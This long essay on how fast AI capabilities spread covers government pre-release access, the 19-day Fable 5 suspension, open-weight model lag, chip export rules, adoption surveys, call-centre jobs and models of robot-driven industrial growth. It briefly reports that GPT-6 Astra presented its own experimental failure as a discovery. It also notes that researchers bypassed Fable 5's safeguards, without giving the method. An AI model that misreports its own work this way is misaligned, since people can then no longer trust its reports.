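Government testing may make release delays routine. According to Fortune (2026), a June executive order told federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a broader release. OpenAI cooperated on GPT-5.6 but didn't want this to become the normal procedure. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported OpenAI's complaint that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems.

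### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On the evening of June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the ban included its own foreign employees, so it affected internal use as well as sales. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

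The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem because several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also named the models it had tested, so others could try to repeat the test. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

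On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

A government can stop a model this quickly because every copy runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. It couldn't do the same to an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The practical effect was modest because Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed available, and customers lost only the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. The same pause would matter far more during a takeoff lasting a few months if other developers had nothing comparable.

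### Ten results, then 372

Mathematics is the clearest case of hidden progress appearing all at once. On August 1, OpenAI published new results on ten problems, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits to an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public about five weeks later, the same week Axios published *AI is changing math* (2026). On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

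The number of problems rose 37-fold in just over nine weeks, from ten to 372, but the two counts aren't comparable. Willison (2026) pointed out in August that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that in October the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. Without the same percentage for August, outsiders can't work out how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from trying more problems.

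Publishing everything on one day also hid the pace of the work from outsiders. If the model had produced its 372 results evenly over 12 weeks, OpenAI's staff would have seen about 31 a week, while mathematicians elsewhere would have seen none until the day they were all published. This is a small example of the sudden change that Davidson thought secretive laboratories could cause.

Anyone could read the proofs on October 6, but only OpenAI could use the model that produced them to prove more. A developer could likewise sell drug designs or chip layouts for years without giving customers or rivals access to the system that produced them.

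### How quickly open models catch up

A developer's lead ends when someone else builds an equally good model. The most visible competitors are open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the days since. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results. An open model counted as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

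That test is generous, and the lag grows to six months under a stricter one that requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's. The average score gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, because the best models gain 14 points a year and would need nearly seven months to gain 8. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20 with a score of 151.6. This was above GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, so by the stricter test K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

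How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also varies with the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September report that put the lag at about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly, and an October report that put it at six to seven months for hacking and related skills. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the models have.

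Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. If a developer also uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, its real lead over open-weight models is more like five to eight months.

A lead of that length could cover most of a one-year takeoff, and it could also grow. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and its new AI triples the speed of its research, while its followers' speed stays the same. In the next four months, the leader makes as much progress as it previously would have made in 12, and the followers make four months' worth, so the lead grows to 12 months. Followers could limit this by using the leader's model in their own research, but only if the leader sells it to them.

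Outsiders might also copy a new capability through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Fable 5 has classifiers meant to detect this, and outsiders can't distil a model they can't access. Withholding a model therefore tends to lengthen the developer's lead as well as hide it.

### Limits on rented chips

Competitors need chips as well as methods to match a new capability. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced American AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them from a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 limits such rentals. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

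According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to export or transfer these chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies and later changes in who uses the chips. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

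"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, added up across data centres that work as a unit. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is enough for a business to run a good open-weight model, but a tiny fraction of the 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1.

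The rule controls hardware but not models. It removes a January 2025 export classification for AI model parameters, which the government had already decided not to enforce. A Chinese company can still download an open-weight model as quickly as before, but it will have more trouble renting enough foreign chips to run millions of copies or train a successor.

This could slow open-weight models everywhere, because the best ones are Chinese. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If releases come every 12 months instead of every six, the newest one is on average six months old instead of three. Moonshot's average lag would then grow by about three months, even if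 each new model were as close to the best at release as before. Other companies' releases would fill part of the gap, unless those companies had lost their chips too.

### Time to prepare and time to get ahead

The main argument for holding a model back is that other people can use the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* presents restricted access as a head start for the people who defend important software, letting them find flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and that many partners were using Mythos Preview to write the patches. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, partners who joined in April had until roughly October or November before anyone could download something similar. Those who joined in June had about two months less, and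 organisations outside the programme had to rely on whatever the partners fixed.

Competition limits how long a company will restrict a model for other reasons. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of computing power. Willison (2026) argued in July that GPT-5.6 had made this plan unworkable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions.

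Holding a model back is dangerous because the developer can use it for AI research in the meantime. For example, Fable 5's classifiers also cover help with developing leading AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic restricts this help because it doesn't want to speed up developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own. As a result, its staff can use the stronger model for this research while outsiders get a weaker one.

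So far there is little sign that a few weeks of private use let a developer pull far ahead of its competitors. Mythos Preview was further above the earlier trend than Anthropic had expected from past models, but the company attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. Anthropic also judged that the model couldn't compress two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR later found that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes that judgement less reassuring for newer models.

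The value of private use depends on how much the AI speeds up research. If it doubles the pace, six weeks of internal use yield 12 weeks of progress. If it makes research ten times as fast, they yield 60 weeks, and outsiders would be more than a year behind, at today's pace, by the time the first partner got access. At that speed, even a 24-hour safety review would delay ten days' worth of progress, which gives a company in a race more reason to skip it.

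Early government access might not reveal a capability that a developer keeps to itself, because the June order counts its 30 days back from a broader release. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 42 days before even its partners got it. A developer that wanted its best model only for research might never set a release date.

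## How fast buyers of services take up a new capability

People in most countries can buy a model's work the same day its developer releases it to the public. In 2025 and 2026, though, far more customers tried AI than handed work over to it.

### How AI services reach customers

The simplest channel is an app or website such as ChatGPT, where a person types a request and reads the answer. When the developer puts a better model behind the app, users get it without installing anything. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 ChatGPT helped at least 4 million Americans plan, start or run a business. Founders of small service businesses often do everything themselves, so much of that help probably saved them time rather than replacing a paid worker.

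Software companies can also build a model into programs that people already use, through a programming interface that lets one program send requests to another. For instance, a bookkeeping program can send an invoice to the model and enter the reply in the accounts. To switch to a better model, the software company may need to change little more than a name in its code and test the result, and all its customers then get the improvement. In an early example, an AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, according to research described by Fortune.

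Outsourcing firms and freelance marketplaces sell work by the call, the document or the project. Their customers have already described the work, agreed a price and arranged to check the results, so a supplier can replace some of its staff with AI without the customer having to reorganise. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that TP, a global call centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, another outsourcer, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. These savings are still ambitions, but they show that suppliers have a strong motive to switch even if their customers are in no hurry.

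### How much work can be sold online

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. They ruled out occupations in which workers reported, for example, spending much of their time outdoors or operating vehicles. The remaining jobs paid better than average and accounted for 46% of all wages.

That is a rough upper limit on what an AI without a body could take over if it replaced whole jobs. It could also do parts of other jobs, such as writing a surgeon's notes or sending a builder's invoices. Some remote jobs may be harder for it to take over because they depend on a licence or on personal relationships.

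Trade statistics give a much lower figure for the work that customers already buy over a network from another country. The World Trade Organization put 2023 exports of digitally delivered services at $4.25 trillion, nearly 14% of all exports and about 4% of world output. This total includes finance and insurance, where customers pay for more than labour, but leaves out services that people buy online from suppliers in their own country.

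The Philippines is a large exporter of this kind of work. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is about $21,000 in revenue per worker each year, which covers offices, managers and profit as well as wages. An AI that could do the whole job would have to cost less than that to compete on price.

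If remote work made up 46% of the tasks in the weak-link economy described earlier, an AI that did all of it for free would raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85. Services sold online could cause an enormous boom, but output could grow tenfold only if machines also did most physical work.

### Users, hours and revenue

Surveys of AI adoption give very different answers because they count different things.

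| What the survey measured | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who used AI in the past week | About half | March 2026 |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| The same, for businesses with at least 250 staff | 40.7% | October 2026 |
| US, UK, German and Australian firms that actively use AI | 69% | Published February 2026 |
| Average time executives spend using AI | 1.5 hours a week | Published February 2026 |
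| US workers who say AI does a task they used to give to a person | 20% | July 2026 |

The first row comes from a survey of more than 2,000 adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. Half of the employed respondents who had used AI that week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks.

The longest record of AI use by businesses comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 of them every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function. This broader question immediately raised the figure to about 18%, so joining the two series would show a burst of adoption that didn't happen.

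On the new question, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it would reach half by about the end of 2029.

Short dips in these figures don't mean much. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart in which large companies' use of AI appeared to be falling. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found that use had risen steadily since February 2026 at businesses of every size. Use was much higher at bigger businesses, at 40.7% for those with 250 or more staff and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

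The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It probably differs from the Census figure partly because the Census counts every business equally, and most businesses are tiny. But the survey also found that executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week, so a firm can count as an AI user long before AI does much of its work.

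Revenue is a better measure of how much customers value AI, since they have to pay. In early October, Stewart put annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese AI companies together had about $11 billion. Revenue for all eight companies comes to only about 0.1% of world output. The Wall Street Journal later put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged over the previous two months.

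AI use can grow while revenue stays flat. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a company with constant revenue could be selling far more work each month. Revenue growth can also overstate growth in use, because customers may pay for subscriptions they hardly use. To find out whether AI is replacing people's work, researchers have to ask about the work directly.

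### Handing over a task

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. It reports a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults, whom Ipsos (2026) drew from a nationally representative sample. The survey covered ten common kinds of office work. One in five respondents said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

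Data analysis was the most common example, at 7.1% of all respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and keeping records at 5.3%. Only 25% of the people who keep records use AI for it, the lowest rate of the ten tasks. So AI doesn't necessarily replace the most human work in the tasks where its use is most widespread.

More often, AI helped with part of a task. Even in software design, where 57% used AI, only 10% said it did most or all of the work. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks when AI did part of the work and on 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. The AI may have slowed people down, or they may have used it to do the task more thoroughly.

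These answers show that AI has replaced some human work, but not that it has replaced many workers. If AI takes over the data analysis a colleague did on Friday afternoons, the colleague will usually do other work in that time, but a contractor paid only for that analysis loses the income.

Epoch AI also tested whether AI could replace its own staff. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in Epoch's newsletter, six models each attempted 11 real tasks, including graphic design, research planning and short reports. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

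*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They tended to fail the harder requirements, so this score doesn't make them worth 65% of an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to reason that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the test.

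In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short. The models had one attempt without feedback, which is a harsher test than most new employees face but a fair test of whether a manager could hand over the work without following up.

Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, and didn't have to reorganise the company first. This suggests that a willing buyer can hand over a task very soon after AI becomes good enough at it, though most firms would take longer than Epoch, whose staff know AI unusually well.

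### Call centres

Customer support should be one of the easiest services for AI to take over. It is done in words, most conversations are short, companies already measure the results, and many already outsource it.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found that the number of people working in call centres worldwide had fallen 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in high-income countries at about the time AI chatbots became common.

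In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT came out, call centre employment stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. This comparison is better evidence than the global total because a recession in one of these countries would affect both kinds of work. The difference could still be due to something other than AI that affected call centres in particular, such as customers doing more for themselves on websites.

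American figures are consistent with this. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) cites official estimates of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 by April 2026, a fall of 3.7%. The consultancy WDGC thinks the true fall may be closer to 10%. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that customer service job advertisements are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs are above theirs.

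Yet in the Philippines, the part of the outsourcing industry that includes call centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7%, to reach 1.68 million. The Straits Times notes that AI may still have displaced some workers or kept firms from hiring more. The industry has also cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million for outsourcing as a whole to at most 2.14 million. The old target was always ambitious, requiring growth of about 9.6% a year, so the cut doesn't prove that AI is to blame.

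Work can grow in one country while declining globally if it is moving between countries. AI that translates or helps with a foreign language can make a distant worker more useful to a customer. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that the latest data might show a modern version of what happened on eBay, with people trading labour across borders more easily. In that case, AI would first move some jobs to the Philippines and remove them only later, as it improved.

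AI also makes the remaining workers more productive. In a study published in 2025, an AI assistant helped support staff solve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. If every call centre had that gain and the number of problems stayed the same, 13% fewer workers could handle them. The actual fall was only 5.3%, so either many centres haven't had this gain or cheaper support has led customers to use more of it.

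The fall works out to a little over 2% a year, and at that pace call centre employment would take more than 30 years to halve. But the latest quarter had the steepest drop so far, and employers could cut much faster. Between 30% and 45% of workers in American call centres leave each year. A centre whose AI could do the whole job could shed about a third of its staff within a year by not replacing those who left, so redundancy laws and notice periods would hardly slow it down.

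Half of the call centre workers who change jobs in middle-income countries stay in similar work, such as sales, administration or customer service elsewhere, and they usually earn less than before. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%.

### Productivity, pay and jobs

Call centres are an extreme case. Across whole economies, the measured effects of AI are still small.

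In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine executives in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. These are opinions, and executives may not notice a small change in productivity, but they would probably notice a large one.

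The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for businesses of different sizes. The survey could miss jobs that businesses never advertised because of AI, since managers might not count those as cuts.

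Evidence about hiring is more worrying. The Straits Times describes an August 2026 Stanford study that used American payroll records up to June. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations more exposed to AI lagged behind that in less exposed ones, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The researchers present this as an early description, not proof that AI caused the gap. In June reviews cited in the same article, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

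Pay has changed little as well. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Their 2025 paper found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on either by late 2024, and it ruled out an average effect of more than 1%. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. This is the strongest evidence on wages because it doesn't depend on workers' guesses about how AI affected their pay, but the data is from before AI agents were very useful.

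The decline in American office employment looks like a much bigger effect, but AI can't have been its main cause at the start. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that some white-collar sectors would employ 2.3 million more people than they do if the hiring patterns of 2010–2019 had continued. The decline had been under way for more than three years by February 2026, so it began when AI could do very little office work alone. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may be prolonging the decline.

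A 15% gain in customer support is consistent with almost no gain for the average firm. If an employee uses AI for an hour and a half a week, as the average executive does, and gets twice as much done in that time, their total output rises by less than 4%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) lists the most common uses as finding information, writing, generating ideas, summarising and administration. Saving time on these tasks helps a firm only if its employees use the saved time for something valuable.

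### What holds buyers back

More capable AI would remove some of the obstacles to adoption quickly, but it would barely affect others.

Errors are the most important obstacle that better AI could remove. Suppose an employee takes an hour to write a report and 20 minutes to check an AI's version. If the AI's version is bad, the employee has to write the report from scratch. If the AI succeeds a third of the time, the employee still spends an average of an hour per report, so the firm gains nothing. At a 90% success rate the average falls to 26 minutes, and at 99% to just under 21. After that, the firm can save much more time only if it stops checking.

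The firm needs evidence before it can safely stop checking the AI's work. If an AI gets 300 typical cases right in a row, the firm can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. A big call centre could collect 300 cases within an hour, but an accountant who prepares one company's annual report would need 300 years. Suppliers can help by pooling results from many customers. Even so, buyers can trust a new model much sooner for frequent work with quick results than for rare work whose mistakes come to light years later.

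Liability matters even when errors are rare. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an AI agent that invented all the footnotes while copying an article to a newsletter website. Its cursor then hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers, but it didn't press the button, and the researcher stepped in. A more reliable agent would need less watching, but somebody would still have to pay for its mistakes. A hospital or bank may want a contract that settles who pays before it lets an agent act on its own. An AI company that knew its agent's error rate well could offer to pay, much as an insurer does.

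Access to data can also slow adoption. In the same article, Claude wrote a poor newsletter post partly because it didn't know enough about the writer's preferences. A better AI could learn a firm's habits from its old files within minutes, but only after the firm let it read them. For medical or bank records, that requires permission from managers, lawyers and sometimes customers. Outsourcing firms have an advantage here because they already handle clients' information under contract.

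Firms also have to reorganise, because automating one task moves the bottleneck to another. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than its staff could, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording. According to the article, such shifts will probably continue for years before AI can do the whole job. More capable AI would shorten this process by taking over each new bottleneck sooner.

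AI that was better at using ordinary software would help even more. In February 2026, METR's time horizons for tasks that required an AI to work with what it saw on a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. An AI that could use any program as a person does would need no special connections to a firm's software. Progress may be quick. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games on Epoch's test with the strategy game Slay the Spire, which requires long stretches of clicking on the right things. However, a payroll system leaves far less room for error than a game.

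The law slows the replacement of licensed workers much more than it slows their use of AI, and better AI alone can't remove legal limits. A doctor can use AI to write notes or deal with insurers without giving up any decision that requires a licence. In early October, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses were using AI, a higher share than for businesses as a whole.

Politicians could also add new limits if many voters lost their jobs. The Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the US Federal Communications Commission are meant to discourage American companies from sending call centre work abroad. The Straits Times suggests that clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any such rule takes effect. Bills aimed at AI could slow adoption in the same way.

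### Compared with computers and the internet

People have taken up AI faster than they took up earlier digital technologies. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the internet took two years to reach about 20%, and personal computers took three. AI has spread faster partly because new users already have a computer or phone and an internet connection, whereas the first buyers of personal computers had to spend thousands of dollars.

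At work, however, Bick and colleagues found that employees had taken up generative AI only about as fast as their predecessors took up the personal computer. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, and nearly half did by 1993. Some of the early users had terminals connected to older machines, which gave computers a head start.

AI could still have large economic effects sooner than computers did. Annual productivity growth in America rose by about one percentage point in the late 1990s, some 15 years after the IBM PC came out. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to add 1.4% to productivity over the three years to early 2029, just over six years after ChatGPT's release. That is a little under half a point a year. They made this forecast before AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in 2026.

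## How fast automated factories could expand

Even if AI did all the work that people can do from home, output would less than double, because much of the remaining work is physical. Physical production is the slowest way for a new AI capability to spread. A developer can copy a model onto thousands of chips within hours and sell its work the same day, but building each additional robot takes about as much metal as building the first.

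Production could still speed up enormously, because robots can build robots. Today a new factory is useless unless its owner can find people to run it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots did the work, factories could produce workers as well as machines, and growth would compound.

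### From directed workers to tiny machines

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do, advises them and plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while former office staff double the number of manual workers, for a roughly tenfold gain in physical output. The threefold figure for firms looks high. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* notes that plants near the top of their industry produce only about 50% more than average plants from the same inputs, and that better management, research, computing and education account for only about a third of the spread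 between plants.

Next come autonomous robot factories. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as a network of factories could make everything in the network. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the robots could double in two ways:

- **From factories:** American manufacturers' physical capital was worth about twice what they produced in 2022, so they would need about two years to produce its equivalent. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
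- **From wages:** A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do the work of six labourers earning $40,000 each. It would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots, and building them quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning brings it back to about one.

For comparison, the world's most recent doubling of robots took six years.

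The last stage is manufacturing with very small machines, which can build copies of themselves faster because there is less to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence. The comparisons show that physical things can multiply quickly, but these machines would have to make everything in a modern economy, while rats only have to make more rats.

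Growth would speed up if robots got cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The whole series would add up to six years. Robots that kept doubling once a year would multiply 64-fold in that time. Factories and power plants would have to get cheaper too, or they would limit how fast the number of robots could grow.

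Davidson and Hadshar expect the expansion of automated factories to start after AI has automated most intellectual work. AI can learn office tasks from documents, meeting notes and screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. AI software also doubles in efficiency every year or less, compared with perhaps every one to four years for robots. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI immediately, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

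### What an input-output table records

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaced these rough ratios with official American data. An input-output table shows what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

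The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. On the fastest path, all industries grow at the same rate, and their output goes to three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which explains Binder's method in full, writes this for all industries at once. In simplified notation:

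*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists every industry's output, and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials an industry uses, *D* the equipment it wears out, and *K* the equipment and buildings it needs. A computer finds the highest *g* at which no industry runs short, and the mix of industries that makes this rate possible.

### An economy with two industries

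Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and needs no human workers. An installed machine can make 20 tonnes of steel a year in a steelworks, or two new machines a year in a machine factory. Each new machine takes 10 tonnes of steel.

With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in each industry. The steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the 100 machines that the factory can build. The economy therefore has 200 machines after one year and 400 after two.

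| Change to the example | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 months |
| A tenth of the machines wear out each year | 90% | 13 months |
| New machines take an extra year to install | 62% | 17 months |
| Half the new machines go to consumers | 50% | 21 months |

The one-year installation delay adds only five months to the doubling time, because the machines already in place keep producing. An economy that starts with 100 machines still has 100 after one year, then 200, 300, 500 and 800 in the years that follow. From the third number on, each is the sum of the two before it.

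### One doubling a year

Binder's main estimate is that physical output could double roughly every year, assuming that AI can do all human work but production methods stay the same. The estimate uses tables for 2017 that cover 402 industries. The detailed calculation uses the 398 that are also listed as products, plus one sector for robots and one for computing. The estimate isn't a GDP forecast, because prices would change too much for GDP to mean the same thing.

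Binder's article and Part 1 of the series also give results for other assumptions:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots cost $30,000; plants run as much as they do now | 15 months |
| Plants run at emergency levels | 10–11 months |
| Emergency levels, with costlier mining and construction delays | 14 months |
| The same, with every plant running nonstop | 9 months |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
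| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Nearer two years than one |
| Robots and computing need ten times as much investment; plants run as they do now | Just over two years |

The construction delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Avoiding fossil fuels slows growth because, at today's costs, solar panels with batteries or nuclear plants require more equipment to produce the same energy. Some shift away from fossil fuels may be unavoidable, since building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil reserves.

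In the table, the doubling time rises from 15 months in the first row to over two years in the last. That is a large effect, though Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. The cost of computing is less certain than the cost of robots. The assumption in Part 1 that one server with eight chips can replace more than a hundred workers is based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

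On the other hand, assuming today's production methods makes the estimated growth too slow. Factories without people don't need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. Old methods might also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed far more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which would suit an economy where labour was almost free. With changes like these, Part 3 of the series puts the doubling time at four to eight months. One reader calculated that an economy of machines a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale.

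Delays matter more at these speeds. If machines in the two-industry example were ten times as productive, the economy would double every three and a half months. If each machine also took an extra year to install, doubling would take more than six months.

### The first few years

An economy can't grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 80 machines in the steelworks and only 20 in the machine factory, and nobody can move a machine once it is installed.

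| Year | Machines in the steelworks | Machines in the factory | New machines built | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 86% |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 260 | 100% |

In the first year, three-quarters of the steel goes unused because the factory can't build machines any faster. All 40 new machines go to the factory, and by the third year the economy has the right balance.

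The real American economy is much further out of balance, because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how 71 groups of industries could rebalance without anyone's living standards falling. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the key industries, and take over four years to double if plants run as they do now. Running the plants at emergency levels cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it again to about four. The next doubling takes only about two years.

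During this phase, Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Goods would probably get more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

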